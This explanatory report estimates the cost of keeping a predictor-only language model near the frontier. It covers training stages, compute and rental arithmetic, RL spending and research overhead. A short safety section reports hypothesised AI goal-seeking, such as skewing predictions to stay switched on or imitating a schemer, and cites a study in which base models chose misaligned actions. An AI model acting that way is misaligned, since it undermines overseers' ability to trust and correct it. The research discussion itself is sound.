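# What it would cost to keep a predictor-only AI model near the capability frontier

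## What is a predictor-only model, and what does "near the frontier" mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build one in stages. The first and longest stage, pretraining, adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. Later stages turn the result into the assistants and agents that people use. The most important later stage is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers or actions and training adjusts it to earn more reward.

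A predictor-only model never goes through the reinforcement learning (RL) stage of training. Some AI safety researchers want someone to maintain one that is nearly as capable as the strongest systems, as a less goal-directed source of forecasts, research help and advice. The cost depends on how pure the predictor has to be and exactly what it has to match, both of which people tend to define loosely.

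### One question, before and after reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient example because the company published the model's scores both after pretraining and after all training was complete. The model was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token.

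Take a maths question: how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 5? There are 142 multiples of 7 in that range, 28 of them are also multiples of 5, and the answer is 114. (The training steps below are DeepSeek's; the model outputs are illustrations.)

During pretraining, the question is treated like any other text. Suppose a web page works through it and reaches "142 − 28 =". The network gives some probability to "114" as the next token. If that probability is 0.6, the penalty, or loss, is −log₂ 0.6, about 0.74 bits. At 0.9 it would be 0.15 bits. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. This procedure doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so if the page gave the answer as 113, training would raise the probability of "113" instead.

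Pretraining produces the base model. If it is given only an exam question, it may well produce another exam question, since that is what comes next on many web pages. Evaluators avoid this by putting solved problems before the new one. DeepSeek used four worked examples when it tested V4-Pro's base model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the model got 64.5% right. With a prompt like that, a base model would probably write two or three lines in the style of the examples and end with a number, which might be wrong because of a miscount.

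Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions followed by good answers. Afterwards, it answers a question instead of continuing the text as if it were an exam paper.

In the RL stage, the model writes, say, sixteen solutions. A checker compares each final answer with 114 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Training reinforces whatever habits lead to 114, including ones that are rare in published writing, because no human solution serves as the target. An RL-trained model might write several hundred words, check that 35 × 28 = 980 and 35 × 29 = 1,015, and fix an earlier slip before giving its answer. DeepSeek produced V4's quick mode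 and its two slower "thinking" modes by running RL with different penalties on length.

Two details of DeepSeek's recipe complicate any definition of a predictor. DeepSeek mixed agentic data (material about carrying out tasks with tools) into mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses selected text. It also applied RL to specialist models for maths, coding and other areas, then distilled more than ten of them into one final model by training it to match their output probabilities.

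### Why anyone wants a predictor

People who prefer predictors worry that a reward specifies what counts as success but leaves open how the model achieves it. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* is a forum essay that won an honourable mention in a contest on corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction and shutdown. It defines a predictor as a model trained on predictive loss, with no later fine-tuning that breaks its calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

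The argument depends mostly on calibration. If a predictor had a goal in the world, such as staying switched on, it would have to skew some of its predictions away from the evidence to serve that goal. Those skewed predictions would be calibration errors, which predictive training penalises at every token. RL has no comparable check, because a reward often arrives only at the end of a long attempt and many strategies can earn it. The essay grants that a predictor will write out a schemer's plans if the prompt calls for a schemer. But it attributes the scheming to the text rather than the model, so that ordinary software wrapped around the model can request predictions, check them, and turn the model off.

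The essay acknowledges a weakness in handling predictions that influence their own outcome. If a forecast of a bank run can cause the run, more than one forecast may be accurate, and accuracy alone does not determine which one the model gives. The essay also gives no mathematical bounds on a predictor's behavior.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, supply some. Their Predictor is the core of Scientist AI, a design for a non-agentic system that Bengio's group set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The main requirement is that training never use the consequences of a deployed prediction as a signal, which excludes RL aimed at future outcomes. Under that and other assumptions, they prove a bound:

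$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among candidates with similar training loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training could increase that share. In an invented example, if one candidate in a billion is dangerous and training can increase the share at most a thousandfold, the risk is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and the increase to be modest because nothing in training pushes toward harm. Both expectations rest on argument, since nobody has measured either quantity for a large model.

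The theorem also does not cover ordinary base models. Scientist AI's training data mark each statement as either an observation or someone's claim, so "X is true" and "someone wrote X" have separate probabilities. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for converting text into this form, but no finished algorithm. Like Scientist AI, a model pretrained on raw text is not trained toward consequences, but it lacks the marked data. Bengio and colleagues also think that simply imitating human writing could plausibly give a model human-like drives.

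The main doubt about predictors is that they can still imitate goal-directed agents. *FAQ what the heck is goal agnosticism*, a later forum discussion of the same idea, concedes that a character built on top of a predictor will almost certainly have goals. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that base models with 6.9 billion parameters and no RL training chose the misaligned of two actions 45% of the time when prompted as an AI assistant.

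### Three grades of predictor-only

"No RL stage" leaves room for three rather different models.

**Human text only** is the strictest grade and the closest to the intuition behind the idea, but large models that meet it are hard to find. In *Trinity Large*, its announcement of a 400-billion-parameter model, Arcee says that most "base" releases have been trained on instruction data, and it offers TrueBase, a checkpoint taken after 10 trillion tokens, which has not. But *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token data mix and more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text made for the curation effort, most of it web pages reworded by models. Every training phase drew on the same mixture, with more maths and code in later phases, so TrueBase was very likely trained on a good deal of machine-written text. DeepSeek filters out some model-written text, according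 to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), but it judges text by whether it adds information. A developer who cared about authorship would have to filter much more strictly and find human text to replace what was removed.

The grade that allows **synthetic text and mid-training** probably includes most base models that developers release today. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts typical mid-training at 100 to 500 billion tokens of curated data, heavy on maths, science and code, meant to teach the model to check results, backtrack and split problems into parts. That is 0.3% to 1.5% of the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's run, so the extra compute is small, though the work of preparing the data may not be.

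Mid-training has a large effect on ability. In *PRISM* (2026), an experiment across several model families, it added 14 to 18 points to the average of six benchmarks, and RL on top of it added another 8 to 12. One explanation, from *Primitives and Paths* (2026), is that mid-training can supply missing skills, while RL combines and amplifies skills already there. A predictor of this grade therefore keeps a good part of what people credit to "reasoning training", but it is less pure, since RL-trained models may have written part of the data.

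Banning synthetic text would not obviously make a model safer, either. When Tice and colleagues filtered discussion of AI out of the training text, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. When they instead kept that discussion and added synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the tokens, the rate fell to 9%. A ban would rule out this more effective treatment. Choosing at random between two options would score 50%, so the 45% looks closer to chance than to a consistent preference. Still, changing the pretraining text was enough to produce the drop to 9%.

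**Prediction plus light supervised fine-tuning** is a slightly less pure grade, but it produces a model that answers questions and follows instructions. A base model in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) solved about 61% of SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, after supervised fine-tuning and before the study's RL stage. That model received a full course of fine-tuning, and one with only light fine-tuning would probably do less well.

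Whether the result still counts as a predictor depends on its calibration and on whom it imitates. The forum essay allows fine-tuning only if the model stays calibrated, and reports that GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training. DeepSeek's final V4 model was trained last by distillation, with no mixed RL stage of its own, but its teachers were trained with RL and it inherits their behaviour. A definition based only on the final training method would count this model as a predictor, which seems plainly wrong.

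Ability rises from each grade to the next, at least on tests of reasoning and agent work, but cost follows a less regular pattern. A human-text model avoids the cost of generating synthetic data but needs more human writing, or more repetition of the same writing, to compensate. The looser grades add the costs of data generation and good demonstrations. The Scientist AI Predictor fits none of the three grades, because its whole training set would first have to be converted into marked statements.

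### Three meanings of "near the frontier"

The simplest meaning of "near the frontier" is equal pretraining compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, which for V4-Pro gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is the easiest target to budget for, but it is only a weak guide to the capability that training produces. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released later in 2026, has at most 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens. The same rule gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half as much.

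Equal prediction loss is a measure of results. To compare models that split text into different tokens, researchers express the loss in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. Lower is better. On DeepSeek's private test sets of internal documents, code and academic material, V4.1-Flash's base model had the lowest figure of the three DeepSeek bases compared, V4-Pro's included, despite the smaller training budget. For a predictor this looks like the natural yardstick, but it has a practical defect: DeepSeek notes that such tests are impossible through the interfaces by which companies sell access to their models. An outsider could not show that a public predictor matches the loss of a closed frontier model.

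The third meaning is equal performance on tasks, which is what most users mean. It does not follow from the other two. Even between DeepSeek's two base models, which have had no RL, V4.1-Flash scores lower than V4-Pro on MATH (61.1% against 64.5%) and much lower on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions (42.3% against 55.2%). Loss is an average over every token in a corpus, and most tokens have no bearing on whether a particular answer is right. Recalling obscure facts may also require more parameters, and V4-Pro has about three times as many.

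A predictor also falls short of a finished frontier model for two other reasons. If it matches a leading lab's compute and loss, it matches only the model that lab had before RL, which the lab then trained further. The predictor is also trained to predict likely text, and the likely continuation of a hard question is often a hurried or mistaken answer. A well-calibrated model will assign such answers probability in proportion to how often they occur.

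Long tasks make this worse, because the model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes, whereas in pretraining it always continued text written by others. If a task has 200 steps and no chance to recover from an error, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 13% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 82%. The two models could be very hard to tell apart by average loss. RL works on whole attempts, so it can reward both the extra reliability and catching errors, but the size of the resulting gap in practice has to be measured.

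A predictor-only model can also outperform post-trained models on some tasks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models match human behaviour less well than their own base versions, across model families and sizes, and that the gap has grown in newer models. So the same predictor, with the same training cost, could be ahead of the frontier at forecasting what people will do and well behind it at fixing software.

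## What does one frontier-scale pretraining run cost, and what does skipping reinforcement learning save?

Renting the chips for a pretraining run on the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs something like $20 million. For the largest closed models of 2026, the figure is probably close to $1 billion, though that rests on a guess about their size. The savings from skipping reinforcement learning (RL) are harder to estimate, because few companies disclose how much RL they do. RL also lets a model do more with the same amount of pretraining, so a predictor may need a bigger run to do the same work.

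### From arithmetic to dollars

The first step is the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to change each parameter. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, so $N$ counts only the parameters used for each token.

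*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, uses this rule to compare models and describes the result as an estimate, not a measured total. Its totals cover different training stages for different models. Comparisons of the large models below have the same problem, because some published totals include RL and others leave it out.

A second formula turns compute into money:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{F \times u \times 3600} \times p$$

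$F$ is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, $u$ is utilisation (the share of that peak the run achieves), 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, and $p$ is the price of one chip for one hour. The denominator is the useful arithmetic one chip does in an hour, so the fraction is the number of chip-hours.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses this formula to estimate what two Chinese developers spent on training. The paper, written for Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI compute, assumes they used Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, at 15% to 35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The utilisation is lower than Epoch AI's usual figure because the H800 moves data more slowly than the better-known H100, though both have the same peak speed.

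### DeepSeek-V4-Pro in full

For V4-Pro, with its 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the first formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At 35% utilisation, one H800 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. The run then takes 7.8 million chip-hours and costs $12 million at $1.50 per chip-hour. At 15% utilisation and $3.00 per chip-hour, it takes 18.2 million chip-hours and costs $55 million.

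Low utilisation and a high price are unlikely to occur together, as are high utilisation and a low price. Denain and Wu treat the ends of each range as 10th and 90th percentiles. If utilisation and price vary independently, that gives V4-Pro a median cost of about $25 million and an 80% interval of roughly $15 million to $44 million. These figures are estimates that use the H800 only to price the computation, and DeepSeek may have used other chips.

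The cost also depends on numerical precision, because chips work faster when they store each number in 8 bits (a format called FP8) instead of 16. Denain and Wu put the H800's FP8 peak at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about 1.5 times the 16-bit figure. At the same utilisation, V4-Pro's range would fall to between $8 million and $36 million. Epoch AI uses a higher FP8 peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ for the H100, which would roughly halve both ends of the original range.

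Utilisation would probably fall, though, because with faster arithmetic the chip spends more of its time waiting for data. DeepSeek did train its earlier V3 model in FP8, so V3 provides a useful check. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $6 million at $2 per chip-hour, which implies that each chip ran at 18% of the H800's FP8 peak, near the bottom of Denain and Wu's range. V4-Pro took 3.2 times as much arithmetic as V3, so at the same efficiency and price it would have cost a little under $20 million. That seems the best single guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. It covers only the final run, not the experiments, failed attempts, data work or salaries.

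Other open models are probably similar in scale. *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. It gives neither the number of active parameters nor the number of training tokens, so the formula can't be applied directly. If nearly all the parameters are in the experts, about 50 billion would be active. Training on 33 to 45 trillion tokens, the range DeepSeek used for V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, would then take 1.0 to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot also reports about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than its previous generation, Kimi K2. With a newer recipe, a project would therefore get a better model from the same compute as an older one, or could match the older model for less money.

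### The closed frontier

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes RL and is about fifty times the compute used for V4-Pro's pretraining alone. If RL took between a fifth and a half of Grok 4's total, its pretraining took 2.5 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

American developers can use H100s, which have faster connections than H800s, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30% to 40%. At that utilisation, with 16-bit arithmetic and the same rental prices as before, all of Grok 4's training would cost between $0.5 billion and $1.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives about $500 million in a footnote. That is at the bottom of the range, as expected for a company training on its own chips.

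The biggest models of 2026 probably used more compute than Grok 4, but their developers haven't released parameter and token counts. The alternative is to start from the hardware. Suppose a lab puts 200,000 H100s, which draw about 300 megawatts, on a single pretraining run for three months (7.9 million seconds), using FP8 at 40% utilisation:

$$200{,}000 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.4 \times (7.9 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

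Every number on the left is an assumption, and 40% of the FP8 peak looks optimistic next to what DeepSeek achieved with V3. At 20%, the same chips would deliver only about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cost is more certain than the FLOP count, because it depends only on how many chips the lab holds, for how long, and at what hourly price. About 440 million chip-hours at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour comes to $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion. A lab that needed 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP but achieved only 20% would have to hold the chips for twice as long and pay twice as much.

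Newer chips change the price of a run less than their speed suggests. One of Nvidia's GB200 packages peaks at about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in FP8, 2.5 times the H100's peak. At equal utilisation, it makes a run cheaper only if it rents for less than 2.5 times as much. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and a GB200 for $4, an invented price, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilisation costs about $900 million on H100s and $720 million on GB200s. If the GB200 rented for more than $5 an hour, the H100 would be cheaper. Anyone budgeting a real run would need a quote for a very large block of chips, which may differ a good deal from the advertised hourly rate.

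| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Assumptions | Cost at rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, pretraining | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | H800, 16-bit, 15–35% utilisation | $5–24 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | H800, 16-bit, 15–35% | $12–55 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | H800, FP8, 15–35% | $8–36 million |
| Grok 4, including RL | 5 × 10²⁶ | H100, 16-bit, 30–40% | $0.5–1.4 billion |
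| Largest 2026 models, pretraining (assumed size) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | H100, FP8, 40% | $0.7–1.3 billion |

All rows use $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

### Renting and owning

Published costs for the same model can differ twofold because one author priced the chips as rented and another as owned. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used both methods on frontier models. For owned hardware, they multiplied the chip-hours by the hardware's depreciation per hour, added 23% for the cluster's network, and then added the cost of electricity. For rented hardware, they multiplied the chip-hours by the cloud price at the time. The rental estimates were about twice as high on average.

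A cloud price covers the provider's profit, the hours when nobody rents the chips, and the cost of buildings and staff, all of which the ownership method leaves out. Electricity explains little of the gap because both estimates include it, and Cottier and colleagues put it at only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing a model.

A more recent example gives a similar, slightly smaller gap between owning and renting. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, an electrical capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion. That is $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing, or $1.14 to $1.43 an hour over four or five years of constant use. Electricity at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about 11 cents, for a total of $1.25 to $1.54 an hour. The midpoint of Denain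 and Wu's rental range is about $2.10. Idle time would raise the ownership figure, and accounting for the longer life of the buildings would lower it.

A new organisation that wanted to train a predictor would almost certainly have to rent chips. At $50,000 per H100, buying the 200,000 chips in the example above would cost $10 billion, which makes no sense for three months' work. An existing lab that trained the predictor on its own chips would record the lower figure in its accounts. But it would also give up the other work those chips could have done, and when the lab is short of compute, that work is probably worth at least the rental price.

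### How much of training is RL?

Until late 2024, RL added little to the cost of training a language model. According to Epoch AI, most models took about 100 times as much compute to pretrain as to post-train, and post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as RL.

The first models trained to reason at length varied widely in how much compute they used for RL relative to pretraining. Epoch AI put the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of V3's pretraining compute. The model generated about 2 trillion tokens in that stage. The RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining its original base model, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning the figure was below 0.01%. The last two figures are misleadingly low because both models first went through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text from other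 models, whose RL other developers had paid for. A predictor trained on synthetic reasoning text would also benefit from RL that isn't counted in its own training compute.

RL spending then grew quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company still spent little on RL, but that companies were trying to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. OpenAI's o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, released four months earlier, and Epoch AI thought this tenfold increase almost certainly referred to RL compute. Epoch also noted that RL could grow at that rate for only about a year before it used as much compute as the largest training runs. Meanwhile, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so none of them needed a new pretraining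 run.

The clearest disclosures from 2026 come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models for it. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold on an unchanged pretrained model, and post-training used more compute than pretraining that model had. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of the compute to "additional training and RL". That share covers more than RL, because Cursor also did more pretraining on the model it started from, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 (*Introducing Composer 2.5*).

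Cursor is also a poor guide to the leading labs. It builds a specialist model and can start from a base model that someone else has paid for, so nearly all of its effort goes into later stages. A lab that has just spent 10²⁷ FLOP on pretraining would need an RL programme of unprecedented size to match Cursor's ratio of RL to pretraining. Still, Cursor has shown that a developer can find uses for RL at that ratio, which nobody had demonstrated publicly in early 2025.

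Research on the best split between pretraining and RL gives no firm answer either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared models that had the same total budget but switched from pretraining to RL at different points. With small budgets, it was best to use nearly everything on pretraining, because RL could not make up for a weak starting point. The best RL share rose as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which the best RL share also rises at first but then falls at large budgets, and pretraining always gets the largest share. Both papers support a substantial amount of RL for a well-funded developer, but neither can show how much a frontier lab does.

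Reinforcement learning could plausibly account for 10% to 50% of the compute used to train the final version of a leading general-purpose model in late 2026. It made up about 17% of DeepSeek-R1's total training compute in early 2025 and more than 50% of Composer 1.5's a year later. The range is a judgement from a handful of cases and is the least well-supported number in the estimate.

### Why RL costs more per FLOP

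RL can use a small share of the training FLOPs and still account for a large share of the cost, because each FLOP costs more when hardware utilisation is lower. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining. For RL, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. At the geometric mean of each range, a FLOP of RL costs about 2.3 times as much as a FLOP of pretraining under the main-text assumption and about 7 times as much under the appendix assumption.

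RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model has to write its own training text. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In RL, the model produces an answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token. An H100 needs roughly 20 milliseconds to read its whole memory, and in that time it could do about 20 trillion operations. If 40 billion parameters fill the memory, producing one token for one answer takes only 80 billion operations, or 0.4% of the chip's capacity in that time. Developers get around this by generating many answers at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. But every unfinished answer needs its own memory, and long answers need a lot of it. Some answers also take much longer than others, and some have to wait while a program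 compiles or a test runs.

RL also takes more arithmetic per token. The formula in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives 10 operations per parameter per token for the settings in that study, compared with 6 for ordinary training. Part of the difference is that the model must generate each token before it can learn from it.

The estimated cost of DeepSeek-R1's RL stage depends heavily on utilisation. Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 million implies roughly the same utilisation as pretraining. At 10% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the stage's 6 × 10²³ FLOP would cost about $3.4 million on H800s, more than half of what V3's pretraining cost.

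The table converts an RL share into money, with pretraining at the middle of Denain and Wu's range (23%).

| RL share of training FLOP | RL cost per $100 of pretraining, at 10% utilisation | The same, at 3% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 | $7 |
| 10% | $25 | $80 |
| 30% | $100 | $310 |
| 50% | $230 | $720 |

For a V4-Pro-sized model with $20 million of pretraining, skipping an RL stage that made up 10% to 30% of the FLOP would save $5 million to $20 million in the better utilisation case. For a billion-dollar run, it would save $250 million to $1 billion. The bottom right of the table is probably too pessimistic for a lab that does RL on a huge scale, since it would have a strong incentive to raise utilisation above 3%. The disclosures are also ambiguous, because a company may measure its compute in chip-hours. In that case, the figure already accounts for low utilisation, and an RL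 share of 50% means that RL was half the bill.

### Tasks and environments

RL also requires environments in which the model can practise, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. Each task in an environment comes with a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI labs about what these cost. Most tasks sold for between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack could reach $300,000. Exclusive use cost four to five times as much.

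A hypothetical order of 100,000 tasks would therefore cost between $20 million and $200 million. That is one to several times the cost of the pretraining run for a model the size of V4-Pro. The cost is smaller relative to the budgets of the largest labs. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and they compare that with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026.

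The compute for training on a task may cost about as much as the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task for one training run. Using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize sells RL environments, so it benefits if buyers think of compute as the expensive part. The $15 rate is also high for some models. Cursor charges $2.50 per million tokens for Composer 2.5 output, which would lower the $480 to $80.

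A predictor trained only on human text would save this money. Labs also use environments to produce records of successful attempts, which they use in mid-training or supervised fine-tuning. Training a predictor on records of agents at work would still require somebody to have built the environments, and probably an RL-trained model to have produced the records.

### Little information, large effect

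In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a theoretical argument that RL is a very inefficient use of compute, which would make skipping it look worthwhile. He compares training methods by how much information a model can receive for each token it processes.

In pretraining, every token carries some information. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, or about 11 once we account for some tokens being far more common than others. A model that has already learned a lot can predict most of that information from context, and Ord estimates that each token adds only about 3 bits for most of training. As a check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's parameters, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens, and again gets 3 bits per token.

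In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model learns one thing at the end of a whole attempt. If it passes with probability $q$, the information in the result is

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

A pass-or-fail result gives at most 1 bit of information, when the model passes half the time. It gives 0.14 bits at a pass rate of 2%, which is about the lowest rate that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted in a task. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for a competition maths problem, so it received less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, so it yields less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the shift to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

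These are ceilings on what a model could learn, and Ord interprets them cautiously. A grader can give partial credit, and some bits are more valuable than others. Whether a program works matters more to a programmer than the exact wording of an old forum comment. Developers have since found ways to supply more information per attempt. Cursor found that a single score for an attempt of several hundred thousand tokens gives the model little information about which step went wrong. For Composer 2.5, it inserted a short hint at the point of a mistake, measured how the hint changed the model's probabilities, and trained the model toward those probabilities without the hint. This gives the model a detailed signal about that specific step. Epoch AI notes that better algorithms can make RL considerably more efficient, and that OpenAI had little reason to economise when RL was still a small part of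 the total cost.

RL has plainly worked, which is the stronger reason not to judge it by Ord's ratio. Ord's own hypothesis is that RL teaches a narrow set of skills very well, while pretraining teaches a little about everything, including things the developers never thought to test. If he's right, a predictor would lose most in the areas that labs choose for RL, such as maths and software, and little elsewhere.

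In those chosen areas, RL's value per dollar has been very high. Epoch AI estimates that the post-training methods behind reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, which uses round numbers for GPT-4.5, a developer using the older methods spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the newer methods, the developer could match that performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. A developer who had to match it through pretraining alone would save at most $2 million on post-training and spend an extra $180 million on pretraining.

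The factor of ten is a rough estimate that Epoch AI based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. It also dates from a time when labs did very little post-training, and the first few million dollars spent on RL probably improved models more than the next few hundred million did. Whether skipping RL saves money depends on what "near the frontier" means. If the predictor only has to match a leading lab's pretraining compute or prediction loss, skipping RL saves the whole RL budget. If it has to match a finished model at maths or programming, skipping RL makes it more expensive, and at the top of the frontier a pretraining run ten times larger would cost around $10 billion.

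## What would a year of keeping up cost in full?

A predictor starts to become outdated when its training ends, so keeping up means paying for new versions. Each one needs experiments, data and staff as well as a training run, and matching the frontier gets more expensive every year. Matching the largest closed pretraining run in each year from 2026 to 2028 would cost roughly $14 billion to $25 billion for the final runs alone, and several times that for a project that had to do its own research. Staying a year behind would cost roughly a tenth to a fifth as much.

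### The compute around the final run

Before the final run, which produces the released model, a developer trains many smaller models to compare designs and data mixes, generates synthetic text, and trains some models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Total research compute spending was therefore 10.4, 4.4 and 8.1 times the spending on final runs, respectively, so for every dollar of final training the companies spent another $3 to $9 on other research compute.

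The totals for the two Chinese companies, $141 million over a year at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai, come from their listing documents. Denain and Wu matched each total with the models the company released over a period starting one quarter later, because a developer pays for the compute some months before a release. They converted FLOP into dollars with the formula in the previous section and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, rental price and the size of undisclosed runs.

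The OpenAI figure is for 2024 and comes from investor documents that reached journalists. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute that year and booked $1 billion of a research compute cost that it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years, which implies $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion altogether. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8%. For the largest run, GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The low values together give $130 million and the high values give $1.2 billion, so the true share could easily be half or double the central figure.

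Another reason MiniMax's 22.6% is shaky is that about 40% of its final-run compute is Denain and Wu's guess for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, or a multiplier of 4 to 16. That share is somewhat too low, because the research spending in the denominator still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video. Z.ai's share is too high, and its true multiplier is higher than 8, because its filing reports only the fees it paid to outside compute providers and omits any research on its own machines.

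This evidence suggests a range of 4 to 10 for a general-purpose AI company. A predictor project should fall lower in that range, since it wouldn't pay for research on RL or video generation. It is hard to judge how much lower, because none of the three companies breaks down its research spending by purpose.

### How much of that a follower needs

A project that copies known recipes can, in principle, skip many experiments. Denain and Wu list several ways a company behind the frontier can learn from those ahead, including published papers, rumours, training on the leaders' outputs, and knowing that something is possible. If this lets followers skip many experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax appears to fit this pattern, but it also had unusual help. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to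 train on. Z.ai is also a follower, but its share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's share is too if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

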